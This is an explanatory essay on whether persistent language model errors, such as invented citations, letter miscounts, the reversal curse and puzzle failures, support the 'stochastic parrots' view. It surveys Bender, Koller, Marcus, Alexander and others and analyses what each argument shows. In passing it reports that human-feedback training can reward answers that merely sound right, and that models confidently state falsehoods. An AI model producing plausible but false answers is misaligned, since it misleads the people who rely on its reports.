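# Do persistent language model errors vindicate the "stochastic parrots" view?

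## Language models, the parrot metaphor and the errors in dispute

"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot can repeat human speech without knowing what the words mean. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors introduced the phrase in 2021, and it has since become shorthand for the view that these systems do not understand what they write. People who hold this view often support it with the models' mistakes, such as references to nonexistent books, miscounted letters and botched multiplications. Others dispute whether the mistakes support it, and the dispute is hard to follow without some idea of how the models work.

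### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is usually a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Splitting text into single letters would make every sentence very long, while a fixed list of whole words would leave out new names and unusual terms. The usual compromise is byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture sets out in steps. It starts from single characters, merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a body of text into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The model receives each token as a numbered item with no spelling attached, which matters a good deal when someone asks it to count letters.

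A teaching example from Stanford University shows how a model generates an answer one token at a time. The model has to continue a text consisting of the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" followed by "A:". It might give "Charles" a probability of 0.70, "Darwin" 0.20, and all the other tokens in its vocabulary 0.10 between them (all figures here are invented for illustration). Software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model computes new probabilities for the longer text. After "Charles" it might give "Darwin" 0.96, "Dickens" 0.02 and everything else 0.02. The probability of the whole answer "Charles Darwin" is then 0.70 × 0.96, or about 0.67.

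Models build answers of any length this way, one token at a time, and each chosen token becomes part of the text that shapes the next choice. If the model happens to draw "Dickens", it may well continue with a sentence that suits Dickens. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of research on false output, describes this as a snowball effect, in which one early mistake leads to more.

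The probabilities come first from pretraining, the longest stage of a model's training. The model gets a stretch of real text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers inside the network) so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. The adjustments are meant to reduce a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. If the right token is "Darwin", the penalty is about 0.04 when the model gave it a probability of 0.96 and about 3.9 when the model gave it 0.02. The process repeats over trillions of tokens, and nobody marks the sentences as true or false. Still, a model can hardly predict "Darwin" reliably without storing, in some form, the link between the man and the book, and much of the argument about understanding is over whether storing such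 links counts as understanding.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text, so it may follow a question with five more questions. Post-training makes it answer instead. Developers train the model first on example conversations and then on human ratings. In this second step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. The effect on truthfulness is mixed. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a finding that such training made models more truthful on several tests, but it also cites a warning that the scoring model is an imperfect stand-in for truth, so the training can reward answers that merely sound right.

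From late 2024, developers added reasoning training, a further kind of post-training, on a large scale. The model writes out long working before it answers, and a program checks the final answer against a known solution or runs the model's code to see whether it works. Training then makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. The reward depends on whether the answer is right rather than on resemblance to human text. The working also serves as scratch paper. Once the model has written down a carried digit, that digit is part of the text from which it predicts the next token.

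Many products also connect the model to a search engine, a calculator or a program that runs code. The model writes a request in a fixed format, the surrounding software carries it out and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues writing. Multiplying two numbers correctly with a calculator is therefore a different achievement from doing so without one, and an error rate means little unless we know which tools the model had.

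### The 2021 paper and the claim behind it

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models were getting too big. None of the later training was in wide use at the time. Their table of recent systems runs from Google's BERT of 2019, with 340 million parameters, to Google's Switch-C of 2021, with 1.57 trillion. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best known of them, had 175 billion and was trained on 570 gigabytes of text. Most of the paper concerns the problems with this growth. Training used a lot of energy. The text came from the web in quantities too large for anyone to document, overrepresented dominant views and contained abusive language. Researchers put effort into beating leaderboards. The paper also warned that readers would mistake fluent output for the considered words of somebody accountable for them.

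The other two authors were Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Gebru and Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team, and before publication Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru left Google in December 2020 over the dispute. Google said she had resigned, but she said she had been fired. The dispute brought the paper an unusual amount of press for academic work.

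The famous definition is one sentence in a passage on why people find machine-written text coherent. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities of how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning".

The technical terms "form" and "meaning" come from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). It defined form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, pixels or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. Bender and Koller represented this relation as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent that the expression can evoke, and they used "understand" for the process of getting from *e* to *i*. Since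 a body of text contains only expressions and no intents, they argued that a system that learns from text alone has nothing from which to learn the pairing, however much text it gets.

They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat by telegraph over an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of their messages, then cuts the line and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the person at the other end, who is being chased by a bear and has a few sticks, asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never connected the word "sticks" with actual sticks, so it can't give a useful reply.

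According to this argument, how a system was trained limits what it can have learned. If the argument is sound, it applies even to a model that never makes mistakes. But errors are relevant to a prediction that Bender and Koller attached to it, that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The 2021 paper also cited evidence of this kind, from experiments in which researchers removed telltale cues from test questions to show that the models had been relying on them. The argument from errors is that a model's mistakes show it does not understand what it writes, and in public debate it has largely displaced the more abstract argument about form.

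The original claim was about language models, a term Bender and Koller used for systems trained *only* to predict strings of text. A chatbot of 2026 has also been trained on human ratings and on answers checked by a program, so it does not strictly fit that definition. Bender still applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" to ChatGPT and similar chatbots, for instance in the 2024 lecture *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. The two sides disagree about whether the added training supplies any of the missing *i*'s.

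### The errors

Hallucination is the general word for a fluent, confident statement by a model that is false or unsupported. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with 600 billion parameters, for lead author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

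An invented citation is a hallucinated reference to a paper, case or book that does not exist. The same researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, with web search off. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and a model from Meta's Llama family gave a third, from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. Each answer looks just like a correct one, which is why such references mislead people who rely on them.

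Other errors involve facts that the model plainly has. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, but failed to name Cruise when asked who Pfeiffer's son is. Researchers call this the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". To a person, the two sentences state the same fact, so the failure looks like good evidence that the model stored a sequence of words rather than a fact.

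Letter counting attracts the most ridicule, because a child can do it. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. Meta's assistant and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

Language models' arithmetic errors are typically near misses. Asked to multiply 4,827 by 6,394 immediately, with no written working or calculator, a model might answer 30,861,438 (an invented but typical error) instead of 30,863,838. The answer has the right length and the right first and last digits, but is wrong in the middle. Someone who had learned the school method and slipped could make the same mistake, and so could a system that had only learned what products of large numbers tend to look like, so the wrong answer alone does not distinguish between them.

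Finally, a model's answer may change when a problem is reworded. Bender and Koller report an early case from Niven and Kao (2019). BERT had scored surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao then added copies of the test items with one part negated, so that particular words no longer hinted at the right choice, and BERT's score dropped to the level of guessing. Later researchers have changed the names or numbers in known school mathematics problems, or added an irrelevant detail, and measured how far accuracy falls. These variant tests bear on understanding more directly than a factual error such as a wrong birthday does, since a person who could solve the original problem would usually solve the altered one.

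### What is in question

These errors date from different years and different models, and larger models, reasoning training and tools have not affected them all in the same way. One question about each error is how often it occurred in successive models and how often it still occurs at the end of 2026. Another is what its disappearance or persistence shows about the model's understanding. An error might disappear because the model now grasps something it did not grasp before, because developers trained it on that very question, or because it uses a calculator. An error might persist because the model lacks understanding, or because of how it receives text, for example as tokens that group several letters together.

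Critics of the technology disagree about how much the trend matters. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) describe one camp that still uses some form of the parrot metaphor to counter hype and another that sees improvements in the models as a reason to revise the criticism. They think both camps have misdiagnosed the problem, which they see as the way these systems work and who bears the burden.

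People interpret the errors in three ways. On the prediction-only view, the errors show that the models do nothing but predict word forms. On the repairable-fault view, each error has a specific technical cause that developers can remove, so the errors are poor evidence about understanding. On the training-statistics view, errors depend on what was common or rare in the training text, even in models that have real abilities.

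The three views lead to different expectations. If the prediction-only view is right, and its supporters accept Bender and Koller's forecast about sensitive tests, fixing one error should leave closely related errors in place. For example, a model trained on the letters of one word should still make mistakes with another. On the repairable-fault view, an error and its variants should disappear once its particular cause is removed. If the training-statistics view is correct, accuracy should still depend on how familiar a question is, with mistakes concentrated in questions that involve obscure people, unusual numbers or odd phrasing long after models get the common cases right.

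## The case that the errors show prediction without understanding

People who hold the prediction-only view usually argue that a model produces its correct answers the same way it produces its false ones, by predicting likely wording, so a false answer is evidence of how the correct ones came about. Their argument does not usually depend on the number of mistakes. On this view, a high test score means only that likely wording and true statements often coincide.

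### Right by chance

Bender put this most bluntly in her 2024 lecture, at Harvey Mudd College in California. All that a language model can learn about, she told the audience, is form. On her slides, Bender concluded that when a chatbot's output is correct, "this is just by chance". "You might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball, right?" she added, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, a student newspaper's report of the evening. (A Magic 8 ball is a toy that shows a random stock answer when someone shakes it.)

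Read charitably, Bender's comparison means that truth plays no part in how the model picks its words. Taken literally, it is wrong, because the toy has the same few answers for every question, while a model that assigns "Darwin" a probability of 0.96 will name the right man almost every time. But Bender can't have meant that chatbots are no more accurate than a toy, because the same slides discuss an imagined chatbot that is right 95% of the time, which she thinks might be more dangerous than one that is right half the time because people would stop checking it. On the charitable reading, the model is like a pupil who copies whatever answer most of the class has written down. The pupil will get high marks in a good class without working anything out, but will also copy the answer when most of the class is wrong, and will have no way to notice.

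In her newsletter post *Information literacy and chatbots as search* (2024), Bender explains why she puts so much weight on training. She accepts that search engines also rely on statistics, but engineers train them to rank documents by relevance and reliability, which is what the search engines are then used for. Engineers train language models to produce plausible continuations, which companies then present as answers.

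One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first runs a web search and the model then summarises the documents it finds. Bender thinks this changes little, because the summary is still machine-written text. It can include wording from the model's training data instead of the documents, and it can leave out something important without the reader noticing. She calls the output papier-mâché, even when it is made from good data. These are reasons to expect errors from such systems, but they don't establish how many, and a model given the right document could still be wrong far less often than one without it.

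She also argues that even a chatbot that was always right would be a bad way to find information, because people would no longer compare sources or refine their questions. When others reply that people make mistakes too, she answers that people are accountable for what they say.

### Indifference to truth

Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by drawing on the philosophy of lying. They use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense of "bullshit", which is speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Liars have to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a student bluffing through an essay on a book they haven't read doesn't, and may even get some things right.

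Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT fits the definition of bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing text. Hicks and colleagues call the result "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They are less sure about "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is up to. They also concede that likely sentences are often true, since people write more truth than falsehood, so a system that is indifferent to truth can still do better than guessing.

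They object to the word "hallucination" because it implies that an error is a malfunction. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a version for general readers in Scientific American, they compare ChatGPT with Macbeth, whose normally reliable eyesight fails when he sees a dagger that isn't there. When ChatGPT produces a false sentence, they say, nothing has failed, because the program is doing what it always does. Bender objects to the word partly for the same reason, saying it makes a model sound mostly right with occasional slips. In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "bullshitting" as well as "hallucinating" and "confabulating", because all three terms are borrowed from descriptions of the human mind.

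The Glasgow argument relies on the claim that nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. That was a fair description of pretraining, but it doesn't fit reasoning training, which rewards correct answers. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also suggest that a selection process can give a system something like an intention. ChatGPT's training favoured text that sounds like a normal conversational partner, so ChatGPT, loosely speaking, tries to sound like one. By the same logic, training that favours correct answers would give a model something like the aim of being correct, at least in mathematics and programming. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mentioned OpenAI's plans for training on step-by-step reasoning, but doubted that it would solve the problem completely and wondered whether the result would still be a large language model. Their argument holds up better for questions whose answers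 a program can't grade.

### The argument in premises

Neither Bender nor the Glasgow philosophers lay out the argument from errors as a list of premises. A reconstruction that stays close to what they say would run as follows:

1. Language models make mistakes that nobody who understood the words would make, such as naming Tom Cruise's mother but not her son.
2. A model produces its correct answers in the same way as these mistakes.
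3. The best explanation of the mistakes is that the model does nothing except predict which word forms are likely to come next. **(This is the weakest premise.)**
4. Predicting word forms is not enough for understanding.
5. So the model does not understand what it writes, even when it is right.

The claim that correct and false answers come about in the same way is true in the sense that the software produces both one token at a time. But people also use the same brain and mouth for true and false statements. Wrong answers alone aren't enough to settle the question that matters, which is whether the network does the same thing internally when it multiplies two numbers as when it guesses a stranger's birthday.

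Bender and Koller tried to show with their octopus thought experiment that prediction is not enough for understanding. Their argument does not depend on models making mistakes. Readers who accept it hardly need a list of errors, and such a list can't replace the argument for readers who reject it.

The premise about the best explanation is the weakest, for two reasons. First, many of the mistakes have rival explanations. A model that reads tokens instead of letters is likely to miscount the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" whether or not it understands what the word refers to. Second, the phrase "nothing except predict" is a problem because, although pretraining trains a model to predict text, some text is very hard to predict without doing more. A system that could always predict the last line of a long multiplication, for any pair of numbers, would have to be able to multiply. An error shows that the model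 failed to do what the question needed, but concluding that it never does anything of the kind requires a further argument.

Some errors are better evidence of prediction without understanding than others. If only the wording of a question changes and its meaning stays the same, a system that works with meanings should give the same answer. A large drop in accuracy would be hard to blame on spelling or missing facts. BERT's score in an older test fell to chance once the telltale words were gone, which is stronger evidence for the prediction-only view than any number of factual errors, such as wrong birthdays.

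### Gary Marcus and the missing rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, also thinks the errors reveal something basic, and he has said that the parrot metaphor captures something real. Unlike Bender, who thinks the models lack meaning, Marcus thinks they lack abstract rules with variables that can take any value. He accepts that the networks build rich internal representations, but thinks these are the wrong kind for reliably applying a rule to a new case.

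His favourite recent example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of disks, *n*: the player moves the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target peg, then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 255 for eight.

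In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that language models solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles well but failed completely on larger ones. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus treated this as a fundamental failure. He wrote that people also fail on large towers, but often because they run out of memory. He argued that a model's success with four disks can fool people into thinking the model has found a general solution.

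A breakdown on large towers is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A system that has the right rule but slips on one move in a hundred would complete three disks (7 moves) without error about 93% of the time (0.99⁷), and eight disks (255 moves) about 8% of the time (0.99²⁵⁵). Its scores would fall from near-mastery to collapse even though it used the same rule throughout. To support Marcus, researchers would have to examine the moves and find that the system stops following the rule, rather than following it with occasional slips.

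Marcus returned to the puzzle in 2026 in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, which describes a Tufts University study of models that control robots. On a version with three blocks, the best of these models succeeded 34% of the time, while a hybrid of a neural network and a rule-based planner succeeded 95% of the time. The hybrid had not been trained on four blocks but still succeeded 78% of the time with them, while the robot models failed every time. The hybrid also used far less energy. Marcus acknowledges that its makers built it for this purpose. The result is good evidence that explicit rules help with a puzzle that has explicit rules, but the robot models in the study are very different from a chatbot with reasoning training.

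Marcus has recommended such combinations of neural networks and explicit rules, usually called "neurosymbolic" systems, for decades, and he now sees companies following his advice in commercial products. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he attributes the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to a conventional program at its core, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested conditions. He also considers any tool that lets a model run code neurosymbolic, since the code is symbolic.

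If a model lacks rules, as Marcus argues, engineers can supply them, and the errors should become rarer. If it lacks any link between words and what people mean by them, as Bender argues, attaching a planner won't provide one. Marcus's view is also easier to test. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning replied that a network can learn to manipulate symbols without built-in rules. A network that did this reliably, without tools and on problems much larger than those in its training, would show that they were right. Cases in which the model writes code are harder to judge. Marcus credits the symbolic program, but a model that writes a correct program for *n* disks has written the general rule, including its variable.

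### Can an error confirm a description?

Bender has also explained the phrase in a way that makes the errors less important than its users tend to assume. In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she said that she and her co-authors chose the phrase to make vivid that the models handle only the form of language. She would now rather people thought of the verb "to parrot" than of the bird, since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. "Stochastic" conveys that the output is not a word-for-word copy. In her view, the phrase is not an insult when applied to a language model, "because it's just a description".

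If "stochastic parrot" only describes how engineers build and train a language model, no test score could disprove it, however much models improve. That means errors can't confirm it either, because of a basic rule of probability: if seeing an error should make us more confident of a claim, then seeing no error should make us less confident.

Suppose someone gives the claim "this model only predicts word forms" a probability of 0.5 before a test, and thinks the model would make a certain error with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false (again, all the figures are invented). If the error occurs, the probability of the claim rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. If it doesn't occur, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 0.2. Now suppose the claim is a pure description, equally compatible with errors and with perfect answers. Then the error is as likely if the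 claim is true as if it is false, and the probability of the claim stays at 0.5 whatever happens. Supporters of the phrase can choose either version, but they can't count the errors as evidence and dismiss the successes as irrelevant.

Descriptions can still be wrong. Anyone can read how engineers pretrain a model and confirm that the process consists of predicting tokens. But the phrase "without any reference to meaning" concerns what the network has learned, and the training procedure settles that only if Bender and Koller's argument is sound. Bender has not given up that argument. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, she repeated that the only input to models like GPT-3 is form. In 2020, however, she and Koller expected that a system trained purely on text could not even complete "three plus five equals". To that extent, their original view was open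 to evidence in a way that a mere description is not.

### Language models and the systems around them

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, published an essay in March 2026 under a headline denying that AI is a stochastic parrot. She still applies the metaphor to language models, but not to AI systems, the larger products that companies build around those models. She also defends the phrase as a warning against attributing intelligence to anything that produces fluent language, a mistake people make because they associate fluency with intelligence.

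Mitchell's distinction limits what anyone can infer from a chatbot's behaviour. When a product with a search engine and a calculator gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the search results, the request the model wrote or the model's use of what came back. Its right answers are just as ambiguous. Evidence about the language model has to come from tests with the tools switched off. A calculator is clearly separate from the language model, but it is less clear which side of Mitchell's distinction a model falls on if it has had reasoning training and uses no tools.

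The writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio first tried to extend the parrot metaphor to newer products. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (February 2026), he wrote that the metaphor still held. He described agent systems, in which models write and run code over many steps and check one another's output, as a "stochastic flock". He accepted that they had become more capable and that the checking dealt with some of the old reliability problems. He worried about unreviewed software, errors that build up unseen and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible.

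Some weeks later he announced that he was stepping back from the parrot frame for agent systems. He explained in *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, that audiences often stop listening once they hear the phrase, and that Mitchell's essay had made him wonder whether "flocks" was the right extension. He also doubted that he was the best person to defend Bender's work, given her criticism of his own. These reasons have little to do with what the models can or can't do. Bender replied on social media that the hostility to this particular metaphor was not unrelated to misogyny, and he agreed. He still thinks the phrase suits language models, with the reservation that some fields, including his own, use "meaning" in a sense that the models' output does refer to.

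Salvaggio argues more broadly that serious criticism of AI never depended on the products being useless. If so, the errors matter less to the critics' case than either side tends to assume, because concerns about energy use, biased training text and accountability would apply even to a model that made no mistakes.

### Several claims under one phrase

The phrase "stochastic parrot" now stands for at least seven different claims. An opponent of the phrase sorted these claims in 2026 and judged each one. The table lists each verdict and whether errors could count as evidence.

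| Claim | Could errors bear on it? | The opponent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model only follows statistics on which words come after which | Yes, and so could correct answers to new questions | Refuted |
| What looks like reasoning is a surface pattern that breaks down on unfamiliar problems | Yes, more directly than on any other claim | Badly weakened |
| The model has no internal process that counts as reasoning | Only if reasoning means getting the right results | Hard to defend, except in versions that no evidence could touch |
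| The model can't revise its beliefs, because its parameters stay fixed after training | Slightly, if it ignores new information in a conversation | Refuted |
| The model has no goals of its own | Hardly | Refuted if it is a claim about behaviour, otherwise a matter of definition |
| Using language means taking part in a social practice and answering for what one says | No | Tenable, but about social status instead of ability |
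| The model lacks consciousness or some other non-physical ingredient | No | Impossible to refute, and unrelated to parroting |

This list omits Bender and Koller's central claim, that words learned from text alone have no link to anything outside the text. Errors are relevant to that claim only because Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained this way would fail a sensitive enough test.

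It is fair to call the simplest claim "refuted." The claim describes a Markov chain, which keeps a table of how often each word follows the previous few, and today's networks do much more than consult a table. But "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) already treated such networks as a large advance on these tables, so refuting this claim does not refute the paper. The opponent complains that critics who lose on one claim can switch to another without admitting it, because they keep using the same phrase. Bender's interview gives some support to this complaint. At one point she uses the phrase to mean that the models handle form without meaning, and at another to mean that they have no inner life, though a miscounted letter could hardly be evidence about an inner life.

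Errors are most relevant as evidence for the claim about unfamiliar problems. Opponents think this claim is badly weakened because models now reason at expert level in mathematics, and because researchers have found partly coherent representations of the subject matter inside some of them. Supporters could reply that expert performance on some problems is compatible with odd failures on others. That is true, but to support the claim, the failures would have to get worse as problems move further from the training text, and persist when engineers remove more ordinary causes, such as the splitting of words into tokens.

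## The case that each error has a cause that can be removed

Supporters of the repairable-fault view think such ordinary causes are enough to explain the errors. Besides tokens, they blame the order in which the training text stated a fact, tests that reward guessing more than admitting ignorance, and too little room to write out intermediate steps. None of these has much to do with whether a model understands what it writes.

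Since 2020, critics have published lists of simple questions that the models of the time answered incorrectly, and newer models have answered many of them correctly. People who think each error has a removable cause can cite this as further evidence, but its strength depends on who chose the questions, how they marked the answers, and whether the questions were in the newer models' training data.

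### The 157 tests of 2020

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published some easy problems that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had failed. For example, when told that someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, GPT-2 put the total at five. GPT-3 came out a few months later, but OpenAI didn't give Marcus access to it, so an acquaintance, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran new tests for him and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Marcus and Davis (2020) published all 157 results in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*.

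In each test, GPT-3 continued the opening of a short story or statement. There were about 80 openings, and Summers-Stay ran most of them twice, once with the software always picking the most probable token and once with some randomness. Marcus and Davis counted a continuation as a success if it was reasonable, a failure if it was clearly unreasonable, and flawed if it was nearly right or barely possible.

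In one story, a thirsty person with a bad cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything and drinks it. GPT-3's continuation was "You are now dead." In another, dinner party hosts have a dining table wider than the living-room doorway. GPT-3's solution was to remove the door and cut it in half with a table saw. On the random setting, its solution was to take the table apart, which counted as a success. In a third story, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3's continuation moved on to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

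GPT-3 handled other stories well. When the teaspoon held bleach instead of grape juice, it had the drinker end up in hospital. Overall, it produced 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but Marcus and Davis called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the openings to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped any that the game continued sensibly. The 45% failure rate therefore does not show how often GPT-3 failed at everyday reasoning. In their accompanying article for MIT Technology Review, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they still concluded that GPT-3 had the same weaknesses as GPT-2, and that a hundred times more training data had helped, "but only a bit".

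### The first re-tests

In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith noticed that GPT-3's answers had become much more sensible. In January, one of its four contradictory answers had been that walking downstairs backwards with his eyes closed was nothing to worry about. Its new answer was that he should not do it. It also produced reasonable endings to the dining-table and lemonade stories. Smith suspected that OpenAI's contractors were writing the answers by hand, and *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, publicised the charge. OpenAI denied it, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken. About 40 contractors had helped produce training examples for a new version of GPT-3, rather than editing its answers.

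Chance probably explains some of what Smith saw. He had asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, got an evasive answer one day and a good one the next, and took this as a sign of overnight repairs. A reader of the blog asked GPT-3 the same question several times in a row and got both right and wrong answers, so one good answer after a bad one is weak evidence that anything has changed.

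Three months later the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, argued that size alone would remove most such errors. He described a cycle in which a critic (usually Marcus) finds trivial tasks that a newly released model fails and concludes that they need true intelligence. In his account, a bigger model of the same kind then does those tasks, and the critic moves on to slightly harder ones.

Alexander tested this on Marcus's examples. He gave the latest GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. For each one he also tried a similar example of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's to the training by hand, and found no sign that it had. He then tried six prompts that the 2020 version of GPT-3 had failed, and scored the new version 4.5 out of 6.

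Alexander thought some of the remaining errors came from the wording of the prompt. When asked to continue "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", GPT-3 chose "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other that they speak English, so Spanish is a good guess at what such a writer would say next. When he reworded the prompt to ask for the likely first language of someone from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English. The model already had this information, but the original prompt didn't call for it.

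Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He agreed that newer models had fixed some of his examples and were probably more likely to answer any given question correctly. But he thought they were still generally weak at physical, biological and social reasoning, because larger training sets supply more patterns of words but not a model of the world. He added a new example from Davis, in which GPT-3 was told that Sally's cow died yesterday and asked to think step by step about when it would be alive again. GPT-3 allowed a few hours for the burial and nine months for the birth of a new cow.

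Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then re-ran almost the whole set, using 80 openings once each. The new version had 40 successes (50%, up from 45% in 2020), 32 failures (40%, down from 45%) and 8 flawed answers (10%, unchanged). It also did worse on some openings. In one, six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3's answer for how many were left was seven in 2020 and five in 2022. Davis and Marcus objected that Alexander had tested only past failures, so his test could not have detected any deterioration.

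They were right, and the problem is serious when answers vary as much as GPT-3's. If a model has a 45% chance of answering any question correctly, and it is retested on six questions it failed last time, it will get at least four right about a quarter of the time without having improved. Davis and Marcus's own scores have a different weakness. In one 2022 answer, a diner without a spoon spills soup on their clothes, and GPT-3 sensibly recommends asking the waiter for a spoon, or failing that a fork or a straw. Davis and Marcus marked this as a failure because of the fork, the same mark that "You are now dead" had received. They wrote that the bizarre answers had become much rarer, but scores like these can't show that change.

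Davis's index of his own tests, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, runs to July 2025 and includes no later run of the full set. But a 2023 forum post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that the next model, GPT-4, correctly answered all 15 examples that Alexander had picked out. A new list appeared that August, as Alexander's cycle would predict. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, presented 21 problems and argued from GPT-4's answers that the model was unable to reason.

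### The bets

Marcus had offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He disagreed with Marcus about what the failures meant, arguing that if each model solves more of the problems than the last, the current model's errors give no reason to think that progress will stop short of human ability.

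Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. Nobody concludes that a five-year-old lacks the basic ability to reason, so Alexander saw no reason to conclude it about GPT-3. The comparison shows that a low scorer may later reason well. But it doesn't show that the child and GPT-3 made mistakes for the same reasons, and we already know that children learn to reason better as they grow up.

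Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift* that he had offered the failures as evidence, never as proof. He also accepted two of Alexander's forecasts as bets, both about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human mental abilities. Alexander gave a 66% chance that AGI would arrive without a shift towards the neurosymbolic systems that Marcus favours, while Marcus gave an 80% chance that AGI would have to rely partly on symbols. Alexander gave a 40% chance that AGI would need no major new idea of any kind, and Marcus gave 10%.

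Neither bet can be settled until most people agree that AGI exists. Even then, the two men might disagree about who won, because Marcus now counts any tool that lets a model run code as neurosymbolic.

Alexander made a more concrete bet with one of his readers, who comments as Vitor. It concerned image generators, but the argument was the same. In 2022, when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw all three but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought this showed that such systems had no internal model of the world, and that fixing it would take something close to full human intelligence. Alexander thought better versions would fix it soon. They bet $100 on five prompts of this kind. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a generator could get three of the five right in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

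| Date | Best generator tested | Prompts right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The best then available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Staff of Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Edwin Chen of Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern, the agreed referee |

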